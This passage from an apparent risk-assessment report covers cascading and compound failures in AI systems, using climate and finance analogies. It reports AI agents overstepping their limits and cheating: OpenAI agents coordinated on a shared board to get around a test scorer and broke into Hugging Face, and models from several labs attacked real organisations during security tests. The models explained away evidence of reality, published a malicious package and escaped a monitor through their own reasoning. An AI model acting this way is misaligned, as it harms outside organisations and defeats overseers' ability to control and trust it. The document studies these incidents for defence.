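| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 1.7% |

The last two columns assume that each failure causes a random number of further failures, drawn from the same Poisson distribution with mean R. At R = 0.9, two in five outbreaks stop at the first failure, but about one in sixty grows to a hundred or more failures. A company that has seen a few harmless outbreaks therefore cannot conclude that a large one is impossible.

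The closer R is to 1, the more a small change in R affects the expected total. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from 10 to 5, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to 1.7. So an assessor who knows only that R is between 0.85 and 0.95 can only place the expected total between about 7 and 20. If R is 1 or higher, the formula no longer applies. An outbreak may still die out by chance, but otherwise it can continue until few systems are left to fail.

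R depends on both the systems and the connections between them. Suppose an agent posts a trick on a shared board, and one in 200 readers copies it and posts a variation. R is 0.5 if 100 agents read each post and 1 if 200 do. The company can therefore prevent a large outbreak without making the agents more honest, by splitting the board so that fewer of them read each post.

Common causes can inflate an estimate of R. In the 600 pairs where the first agent cheated, the second agent also cheated in 280, which suggests an R of 0.47. But the first agent's cheating caused only 150 of those 280 cases, so the true value is 0.25. If cheating continued from agent to agent at that rate, one initial cheat would lead to an expected total of 1.3 cheats, including the first, rather than the 1.9 implied by the inflated estimate.

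The same caution applies to Vaid's networks, where the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. If imitation explains all of this difference, a cheating agent with three honest neighbours would convert 1.26 of them on average, which puts R above 1. If other similarities between neighbours explain part of it, R is lower.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of spread between AI agents involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Some of them broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a detailed primary account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI gives another in a technical report.

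The agents were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they communicated through a service that supplied them with software. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board. By 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR estimates that about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

Some of this was clearly a cascade. One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others. Agents in separate tests later repeated a technique that another agent had discovered. METR identified an agent that acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

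Other evidence points to common causes. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. Agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, one agent gained unauthorised control over its test machine, and later that day a second agent gained the same control without help. Stopping the first agent would not have stopped the second. Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare among the agents involved, as one would expect if models with correlated errors also share a willingness to join in.

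A mistaken belief was another shared cause. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they thought the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents went looking for information about the scorer so they could get around it, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face.

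OpenAI had already broken the chain once. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and in early July their activity took the software service offline. OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the routes it had identified and resumed the tests on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day. The impossible tasks remained, as did a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of one pathway, but that an assessor must also check other routes and shared weaknesses.

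The published figures aren't enough to estimate R. OpenAI launched new groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the board would have grown even if members had recruited nobody. METR also counted only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group. The records were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents it describes as often unreliable to read much of them. Running the same tasks with and without a board would be more informative than collecting a larger archive of messages.

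How quickly people respond also affects R. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face changed its alerts after the attack so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Suppose each compromised system leads to 0.3 others per hour until someone contains it. If containment takes three hours, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If it takes one hour, R is 0.3 and the total is 1.4.

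### Whether AI forecasting errors spread to people

Errors in a flawed source do not always spread, even when many people have access to it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether the errors of AI models pass into human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three models from different companies answered 568 questions with known outcomes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

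That number overstates how alike the models are. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so all three errors on a question contain the same outcome. If half the events happened and each model answered 50% plus or minus unrelated random noise of about 20 points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

The test of spread used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the two dates, the human forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But this could be a fork, with news as the shared cause that moved both people and models towards the truth. Spiro therefore adjusted for the eventual outcome. The remaining effect was small and not significant (*p* = 0.36). For a question on which people had said 30% and the models 70%, it was a shift of about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95%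 confidence interval from –1.1 to 2.9.

The interval rules out strong influence on this site, but not weak influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the study's own figures an 80% chance of detection would take about 1,300. The design is also weak because the models, such as GPT-4o, came out after the second human forecast, which was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. People could not yet have copied these models, so the test works only if the chatbots available at the time made similar errors.

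Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. Their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any of the models', and the site reports a weighted median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot. People with less experience may well defer to the models more.

Spiro also found signs of influence in the other direction, from humans to models. Before ChatGPT, human errors across five subject areas resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was –0.28. This is weak evidence, because each correlation rests on only five points and only 60 questions came from the later period. But people copying chatbots cannot explain the early resemblance, since they did not yet have them. Spiro attributes it to the models learning human biases from their training data, which would make human writing a common cause of errors in all three.

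### Amplification

Two failures can also do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. This is amplification, and it is separate from dependence. Dependence affects how often failures coincide, while amplification affects how much harm they do when they coincide. If *L* is the loss, two failures amplify each other when

*L*(both) – *L*(neither) > [*L*(A only) – *L*(neither)] + [*L*(B only) – *L*(neither)].

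Amplification often occurs when a system has enough reserve to absorb either of two problems but not both. Suppose a team can review 100 flagged cases a day and normally receives 70. A faulty filter sends it 25 more, and a computer outage reduces its capacity by 25. The team could handle either problem alone, but together they leave 20 cases unreviewed each day.

| Situation | Cases received | Capacity | Cases left unreviewed |
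|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Faulty filter | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Outage | 70 | 75 | 0 |
| Both | 95 | 75 | 20 |

An assessor who tested each problem separately would conclude that neither does any harm. All four situations are necessary to find the interaction.

Turner, Voisin and colleagues (2019), in *Compound climate events transform electrical power shortfall risk in the Pacific Northwest*, made this kind of comparison for a real power system. More than 130 dams supply about half of the region's generating capability. Climate change increases summer demand for cooling and reduces the water available for hydropower. The researchers simulated the year 2035 thousands of times, hour by hour, with each change alone and with both. Added together, the extra summer shortfalls from each change alone came to about half the number from both changes combined, because the rest occurred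 only when high demand coincided with low water.

The model seems to draw each year's temperatures and river flows from separate sets of historical years. If so, the amplification would arise even if heat and low water were independent within each climate, because either can use up the reserve needed to cope with the other. If hot summers also tended to be dry, there would probably be more shortfalls.

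Over the whole year, shortfalls became at least twice as likely under climate change, but the average one lasted about 7 hours instead of 13 and peaked at about 400 megawatts instead of 1,000. Mild winters had nearly eliminated the long, severe shortfalls that used to come with cold weather. An assessor who reported only how often the system failed would have missed this improvement. Turner and colleagues add that a shortfall of 5,000 megawatts could cost more than five times as much as one of 1,000, because it could exhaust every emergency option.

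They also simulated a second plan for the power system, with less investment in fossil fuels and more agreements under which customers reduce their use at peak times. This plan had far fewer summer shortfalls under the same climate changes. Such agreements help whether the shortage comes from high demand or low water, so planners can benefit from them without knowing which will come first. Spare capacity in the review team would help similarly. With room for 120 cases a day instead of 100, the team could still handle 95 during an outage, which is the number a faulty filter would send.

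## Building storylines where probabilities are out of reach

Turner and colleagues could simulate the year 2035 thousands of times because engineers know how a power system responds to heat and low rivers. Nobody has a comparable model of AI developers, their suppliers and the organisations their systems can damage. The most harmful combinations of AI failures have also rarely or never happened, so there are too few cases to estimate their frequency or fit a copula. An assessor can still work out how such a combination could happen and what would stop it.

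Climate researchers use storylines when they can't reliably estimate probabilities. *Storylines* (Shepherd et al., 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of a past event or a plausible future one. Researchers examine what drives the event and whether each driver is plausible, without assigning the storyline a probability. This lets a planner start from a decision, such as how high to build a sea wall, and work back to the weather that would cause each option to fail. When climate models disagree about a region's rainfall and nobody knows which is right, storylines also avoid giving a single probability that could look more exact than the evidence allows.

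*Event-Based Storylines to Address Climate Risk* (Sillmann et al., 2021) links storylines to the stress tests that emergency planners already run. Planners can rehearse for a particular flood without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### From a past disaster to a worse one

An event-based storyline starts from something that happened or nearly happened. The assessor draws a causal diagram of it, changes one condition, and traces the effects through to the harm. Repeating this for other conditions shows which ones matter and where someone could have intervened. Two changes may cause harm only in combination, like the faulty filter and the computer outage, so the assessor should also test changes together.

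Maraun and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a disaster in southeastern Austria in June 2009, when heavy rain on wet soil set off about 3,000 landslides. In *A severe landslide event in the Alpine foreland under possible future climate and land-use changes*, they simulated the same event with different rainfall, soil moisture and land use. In a world 4 °C warmer, the area affected could grow by 45%, although it could also shrink slightly. If warming stayed within the limits of the Paris Agreement, the area would grow by less than 10%, and a change to more climate-resilient forest would cancel out that smaller increase.

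Kornhuber and colleagues report that this work gave local stakeholders options for adaptation. It informs a decision about what to grow on the slopes. Replanting could be enough if warming is limited, but the study does not show the same for the worst case at 4 °C.

A standard way to build such storylines is to simulate the observed event with the same large-scale winds and pressure but different temperature and moisture. Because the weather pattern stays the same, the effect of warming is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation. However, the simulation cannot show whether such patterns will become more common.

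Other storylines describe a whole climate. For southern Africa in a world 3 °C warmer, Kornhuber and colleagues contrast one climate model that produces frequent hot, dry summers with another that produces fewer, and treat both as equally likely in advance. A farm ministry can check whether its plans would work in each. Large ensembles also provide storylines, such as the storm over Portugal that Bevacqua and colleagues found in their simulations.

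A downward counterfactual describes how a past event could have gone worse. *A counterfactual perspective on compound weather risk* (Woo, 2021) applies this approach to combinations of weather hazards. The approach makes near misses useful, because a hurricane that narrowly avoids a city adds little to damage records but is easy to imagine on a slightly different track. Ciullo and colleagues (2021) used downward counterfactuals to test the European Union Solidarity Fund, which helps member states pay for disasters. According to Kornhuber and colleagues, some of the altered tropical cyclones had 90% more impact than the originals.

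A storyline can also follow the harm beyond the weather. PreventionWeb's *Compound risk* describes one based on Australia's fires of 2019–20. Fire damages the power network, heat and smoke keep repair crews away, and demand for cooling rises, so blackouts last for several days. A planner who looked only at the fire might not think to arrange reserve repair crews, who would shorten the blackout once it was safe to work.

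Storylines based on past events can miss combinations that have never occurred. Kornhuber and colleagues suggest also using events from elsewhere, such as huge floods in similar river basins abroad, to imagine one in a particular European basin.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, AI models from four companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find hidden information, and a testing company called Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also acknowledges the unintended access.

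| Model | How it reached a real system | Response to signs that the system was real | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that it was real and continued | Took credentials and user data, deleted an account |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away | Entered a security firm's database |
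| Anthropic, internal research model | Looked for other targets after its own shut down | Eventually stopped | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Looked for other targets after accidentally disabling its own | Almost never considered that the system might be unrelated | Changed settings, read one person's information |
| Google, Gemini | Took three real websites for part of the test | Stopped, according to Google | No information taken, according to press reports |
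| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness in an outside service | Not disclosed | Reportedly altered a company's internal environment |
| OpenAI, model not named | A real website had the fictional target's name | Apparently took it for part of the test | Used credentials to operate the site |

The accounts differ greatly in detail. Anthropic published a long assessment in September, with experiments. Google's account is a short statement in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds the detail about information. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blames Irregular's misconfiguration. According to WUWM (2026), Meta would not say more about what its model did. An assessor can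 therefore build a detailed causal chain only for Anthropic's incidents.

The open connection was a common cause of every incident in the table. Anthropic's models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and their instructions set no limits on where to search. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing at its assigned target. Impossible tasks had similarly led OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face. Some models stopped when they recognised a real system, but Opus 4.7 carried on.

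A model can exceed its limits even when its internet access is intentional. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access and named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not. The institute still found 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in this test. The institute says one possible cause is that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

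Detection times differed even more. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It found the fourth, from January, only in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, Anthropic might have taken longer to find these.

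Irregular has argued that the disclosed cases were not materially separate incidents, because they came from a single evaluation scenario. But according to Anthropic, each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Fixing the connection would have prevented the whole group, but each break-in harmed someone different or in a different way, so an assessor could start a storyline from any of them.

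### Replaying an incident with one condition changed

Even a developer's own account of the chain can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

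Anthropic tested this by restarting its models from points in the recorded runs and changing one thing. This resembles climate simulations that keep a storm's weather pattern but change its temperature.

| Model | Change | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before it committed to the package | More evidence that the internet is real | Acts outside the test in about 45% of replays | About 45% |
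| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | Stops in 0% | Stops in 90% |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 0% | Stops in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | More evidence that the company is real | Engages with the company's site in 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | Engages with the company's site in 69% | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
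| Internal research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stops in 5.5% | Stops in 0% |

The replays suggest different remedies for different models. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but an operator instruction prohibiting access stopped it completely. Mythos 5 gave up its original plan only after an unambiguous message that it was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. The internal research model abandoned the task in every replay where it had explicit permission to give up and had just discovered that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to end its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

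Replays inherit everything the model did before the restart, so they cannot show how often a model would reach that point. Anthropic therefore also ran a simulated version of the exercise from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than ordinary tests would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right that these environments were simulated.

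### Making the package incident worse

Mythos 5's package did limited damage partly because of who installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that check new packages by installing them in isolated environments. The public library that hosted the package also removed it automatically within an hour. A downward counterfactual can change both conditions and also suppose that the developer takes months to find out.

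| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A test environment is open to the internet, and the model runs without its usual safeguards | Observed |
| The model finds signs that the internet is real and continues | Observed, and supported by replays |
| It publishes a malicious package | Observed |
| Ordinary companies install the package | Assumed |
| The library takes a day to remove it | Assumed |
| The model uses leaked credentials to enter companies' systems | Observed at one security firm, assumed elsewhere |
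| A monitor that checks the records afterwards raises no alarm | Supported by tests |
| Nobody notices for several months | Observed in other incidents |
| Companies lose customer data or have to shut down services | Assumed |

The fourth step needs some justification, because ordinary companies had little reason to install an unknown package. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The discovery came about five weeks after the first affected release, before the back door had reached most of those systems. This case makes it plausible that malicious code could enter widely used software and stay there for more than a day. It does not show that Mythos 5 could do the same, and the replays did not test that.

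Suppose ten ordinary companies install the package every hour once it is in use. The number of companies affected then depends on both changes.

| Who installs the package | Removed after one hour | Removed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only security scanners | 0 | 0 |
| Scanners and ten ordinary companies an hour | 10 | 240 |

Slower removal alone adds no ordinary companies and wider use alone adds ten, but together they add 240. Extending the delay to a month would add fewer than one might expect, because Anthropic's test runs lasted only about 10 to 34 hours. Once a run ended, the model could no longer use new credentials, and further break-ins would require someone else to find those credentials.

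Not every installation would lead to a break-in. One of the 15 systems leaked credentials that the model used. At that rate, 16 of 240 companies would be affected, but one case in 15 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, or between practically none and 77 of the companies. Ordinary companies may also protect their credentials better or worse than security scanners do. The storyline therefore gives much better support for saying that several companies could be affected than for the specific number 16.

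The monitoring step contains a hidden dependence, because the reasoning that accompanied Mythos 5's harmful actions also disabled a safeguard. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, designed mainly to detect sabotage, on the record of the incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor also flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack.

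The last task is to find where action would break the chain of events. Comparing this storyline with two others helps separate remedies that fit only one incident from those that apply more generally.

| Action | Malicious package | Real company with the target's name | Internet access allowed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test from the internet | Breaks the chain | Breaks the chain | Not available |
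| State which systems are off limits | Works best just before a harmful step | Stopped the model in replays | Did not prevent the events in the UK test |
| Monitor the run live and stop it | Anthropic's new monitors catch the behaviour | Anthropic's new monitors catch the behaviour | Limited the UK incident after three days |

Isolation is the most reliable remedy when a test does not need the internet. Live monitoring is useful in all three storylines, although in the third its value depends on how quickly it detects a problem. A company can conclude this without knowing which incident is most likely next.

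### AI scenarios and regulators' stress tests

Most published AI scenarios start from expected progress in AI rather than from an incident. The best known, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, came out in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of the company's models, which intensifies the race between the two countries. When researchers find evidence that a later model is deceiving them, a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

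*AI 2027* resembles a good climate storyline in three ways. Its plot is a cascade in which theft increases competition, and competition makes it harder to stop using a dangerous model. It has a clear point where people could break the chain, and its two endings differ because of one decision. But it depends on dozens of assumptions about technology, companies and governments, whereas the package storyline has four steps and one assumed element. Separate forecasts were published to support some of these assumptions. An assessor could also mark each event as observed, supported by tests or assumed, and update the marks as evidence arrives.

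Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is much less detailed. In one of its two accounts, society gradually loses control as AI systems pursue measurable goals that are poor substitutes for what people want. In the other, systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown, perhaps during another crisis. Because Christiano names few events, he makes fewer assumptions that could prove wrong, but it is also harder to tell who should act and when.

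Politicians use downward counterfactuals too, but usually leave out the intermediate steps. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warns that the same gaps could let a more capable or less supervised model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. The warning is plausible, but it skips the steps between a misconfigured test and a national emergency. Filling them in would show which of the letter's proposed federal standards would prevent the outcome. For example, containment requirements would act before the break-in, while disclosure rules would mainly help prevent the next one.

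The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers to prepare scenarios, but for one systemic risk at a time, and it largely lets them decide how many to prepare and in how much detail. The US Federal Reserve, by contrast, gives large banks a common scenario, such as a deep recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and property prices collapse, and estimates each bank's losses. This tests the banks against several shocks at once and makes their results comparable. An AI regulator could similarly ask every developer what would happen if a shared testing supplier left its systems open to the internet for six months.

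### Objections to storylines

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. A reader of the package storyline could make the same mistake.

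Listing a storyline's conditions separately helps readers question it, because they can dispute the probability of each one. This is difficult with a continuous narrative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts from a run in which a model is about to publish a malicious package. The assessor estimates a 5% chance that ordinary companies install it, a 20% chance that it then stays up for a day, and a 50% chance that the model then breaks into several of those companies. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of the whole sequence.

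A low probability for one storyline can make a harm seem less likely than it is, because it applies only to that exact chain of events and many other chains could lead to the same harm. If there were 20 such chains, each with a probability of 0.5%, and no two could happen together, the probability of the harm would be 10%. Judging one storyline unlikely is therefore not a reason to dismiss the harm it describes.

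Storyline authors also tend to choose dramatic cases. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents it reported. This rate shows how unusual the starting point of the package storyline was. It is not the probability that a model with open internet access attacks someone, because the review covered every run where access seemed possible. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

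Choosing storylines by a rule reduces this bias. The contrast for southern Africa came from ranking seven climate models by how often they produced hot, dry summers. An AI assessor could list all known incidents from one year, select some at random, and develop a better and a worse version of each. In a better version of the Gemini incident, the model might check whether the websites were in scope before trying to log in. The selection would still omit incidents that companies had not found or disclosed. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total, according to The Record.

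The hardest objection to answer is that storylines cannot rank risks by probability. Suppose one storyline would cost $1 billion and another $10 billion. If the first is twenty times as likely, it deserves more attention, but we couldn't tell that from the storylines alone. Shepherd and colleagues would reply that an unreliable probability can be worse than none. This is a fair reason not to invent a number, but a company with a limited safety budget still has to choose which risks to address. Comparing actions across several storylines helps when one action works in most of them, but it helps less when each storyline needs a different and expensive remedy.

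Climate researchers can sometimes estimate a storyline's probability after building it. PreventionWeb describes a study of Hurricane Ida, which hit Louisiana in 2021 and left people without power during a heatwave. Using models of storms, heat and the power network, the researchers estimated that a comparable combination had a return period of about 278 years in the climate of 1980–2005, and that this would fall to about 16 years by the end of this century with very high emissions. AI assessors have no comparable model for estimating a storyline's return period.

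They do have estimates for some single steps, but combining them raises the problem of dependence again. The internal research model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs and within 500 in about 94%. If some runs always led it to stop early and the rest never did, the figure would stay at 5.5% however long the run lasted. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth.

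## Testing a dependence model and recognising its failures

An assessor who combines the steps of a storyline into one probability needs a model of how the steps depend on one another. Such a model can fit past data well and still be badly wrong about the cases that do the most harm. There are examples from finance and climate science, each with a sign of the error that a user could have looked for.

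### A tail that was too light

Before 2008, banks pooled bonds and other debts and sold claims on them called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Each CDO had several layers, or tranches. Defaults reduced payments to the lowest tranche first, and holders of the senior tranche typically lost money only after a fifth of the pool had defaulted. That almost never happens if the debts default independently, so the main risk to a senior tranche was that many debts would default together.

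Li (1999) proposed in *On Default Correlation* that modellers take the distribution of each borrower's time until default from market information, such as bond prices, and join these distributions with a copula. Most users chose a Gaussian copula with one common factor. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) set it out in *The Devil Is in the Tails*. Each company *i* has a value

Zᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 – ρ) εᵢ,

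where Z is a market factor that affects every company, εᵢ affects only company *i*, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies. A company defaults when its value falls below a threshold. A pool of 125 bonds contains 7,750 pairs, and the model gives them all the same correlation.

Traders calibrated the model by finding the value of ρ that reproduced the market price of a tranche. The correlation therefore came from the prices other traders were paying, so if those traders underestimated the risk, the model underestimated it too.

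Since ρ describes the pool, every tranche of a CDO should have given the same value. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), who interviewed the modellers for *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that this never happened, because senior tranches always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. Traders called this pattern the correlation skew. In May 2005 Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford, and the skew became so steep that on some days no correlation could reproduce the prices. This happened much more often during the crisis of 2007–08, because investors feared a general collapse and the price of insuring senior tranches rose above any price the model allowed.

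An AI assessor can look for the same sign by fitting a Gaussian copula at several thresholds. Suppose the severities of two failures actually follow a survival Clayton copula with a rank correlation of one third.

| Threshold for each failure | Both exceed it | Gaussian correlation that reproduces this |
|---|---|---|
| Worst half of cases | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| Worst tenth | 5.3% | 0.76 |
| Worst hundredth | 0.50% | 0.88 |

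The last column would be constant if the Gaussian copula were right. It rises, so a Gaussian copula fitted to mild cases would understate how often severe failures coincide.

### How much blame the formula deserves

Salmon (2009), in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, called Li's work "the formula that killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts consider this unjustified. They agree that the model was too simple, but point out that academics and practitioners had described its flaws many times. In one of their examples, a Gumbel copula produced five joint extremes, compared with one from a Gaussian copula with about the same correlation. They argue that many companies would have avoided senior tranches if they had repeated the pricing with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

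MacKenzie and Spears trace the worst damage to the rating agencies. Trading desks that used the Gaussian copula for corporate debt lost heavily, but not enough to destroy a global bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs made up of mortgage-backed securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. The agencies had little data on how such securities default together, so they relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities of the same kind at 0.3, the value it already used for companies in the same industry. The agencies also took default rates from a period in which house prices had risen almost continuously.

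A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much each error can matter. Suppose each debt in a very large pool has a 2% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money if more than 20% of the debts default.

| Model of the pool | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 0.7% |
| t copula with four degrees of freedom, correlation 0.3 | 2.4% |
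| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.6 | 2.5% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3, but a 10% chance of default | 14.6% |

Changing the copula or doubling the correlation multiplies the risk by about 3.5, while correcting the default rate multiplies it by 21. An investor who had the default rates wrong would therefore still have underestimated the risk with a better copula. The relative sizes of the real errors may have been different, but the calculation supports MacKenzie and Spears's view that the formula was one fault among several.

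The modellers kept using a formula they distrusted because their employers' procedures depended on it. Traders wanted to count a deal's expected profit towards their bonuses on the day they signed it, and auditors were more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the model everyone else used. Banks could also price a set of imaginary CDOs each month and compare their prices with the average of other banks' prices. A close match showed that a bank's model was similar to its competitors' models, but not that it was right. Likewise, if AI companies all combined their safeguards' failure rates in the same way, they could agree on an overall failure rate that was far too low.

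### Correct rates with the wrong overlap

Global climate models divide the world into large squares, so researchers estimate local risks using downscaling, which adds local detail and corrects the models' known errors. Zscheischler, Fischer and Lange (2019) point out in *The effect of univariate bias adjustment on multivariate hazard estimates* that most correction methods adjust each variable separately, although heat stress, for example, depends on temperature and humidity together. They found that these corrections often failed to reduce errors in estimates of heat stress and fire risk, and sometimes increased them.

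Quantile mapping, a common method of this kind, shows why. It replaces the highest simulated temperature with the highest observed one, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, then does the same for humidity. This gives each variable the right distribution, but every day keeps its rank in both, so the copula is as wrong as before.

Correcting the individual failure rates can make the joint rate less accurate if their error was offsetting an error in the dependence. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10% of real cases and both fail in 4%. In a company's simulated test, each fails in 20% of cases, independently of the other, so both fail in 4%. The joint rate matches the real one only because the test overstates the individual rates and omits the dependence between failures. If the company recalibrates the test so that each safeguard fails in 10% of cases, still independently,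 the simulated joint rate falls to 1%.

Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning*, compared GenFocal, an AI system they had built, with two established downscaling methods. One of these, STAR-ESDM, is recommended for the United States' official climate assessment. Both established methods underestimated the most extreme values of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, for American summers from 2010 to 2019. GenFocal's errors in the tail dependence between temperature and humidity were 44% smaller on average.

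GenFocal also reduced errors in extreme temperature and extreme humidity taken separately, by at least a fifth, so dependence was not the only source of error in the older methods. Those methods sometimes overstated the risk, tending to predict too many five-day spells of dangerous heat in the Midwest and on the East Coast. Such spells depend on how one day's weather is related to the next, which is a different dependence from the one between heat and humidity. A method therefore needs to be tested on the particular combination that causes the harm.

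This failure shows up when the model's single quantities match observations but a joint quantity does not. Assessors of AI safeguards can detect it by comparing the predicted number of joint safeguard failures with a direct count, even if the count covers only mild cases.

### Dependence that changes

An estimate of dependence can also become wrong over time. In climate projections, for example, the link between summer heat and dryness strengthens. AI systems change much faster than the climate, so an estimate that is right when an assessor makes it could be wrong a year later.

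A new generation of models can raise the joint failure rate of two safeguards even as each one's own failure rate falls. Suppose a filter and an automatic reviewer each miss 10% of harmful requests, and 1% get past both. After their developers rebuild them on newer models, each misses 8%, but 4% get past both because the new models have more weaknesses in common. This is plausible, since Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. The company's reports on each safeguard would show progress while four times as many harmful requests got through. The same can happen without the company deciding anything, if the firm that supplies its reviewer switches to the model behind the filter.

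Wider adoption has a similar effect across an industry. Suppose ten providers have equal shares of a market and each is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. Two firms chosen at random use the same provider in 10% of cases, and both are down on about 0.11% of days. If one provider grows to 70% of the market and three others keep 10% each, both firms are down on about 0.52% of days.

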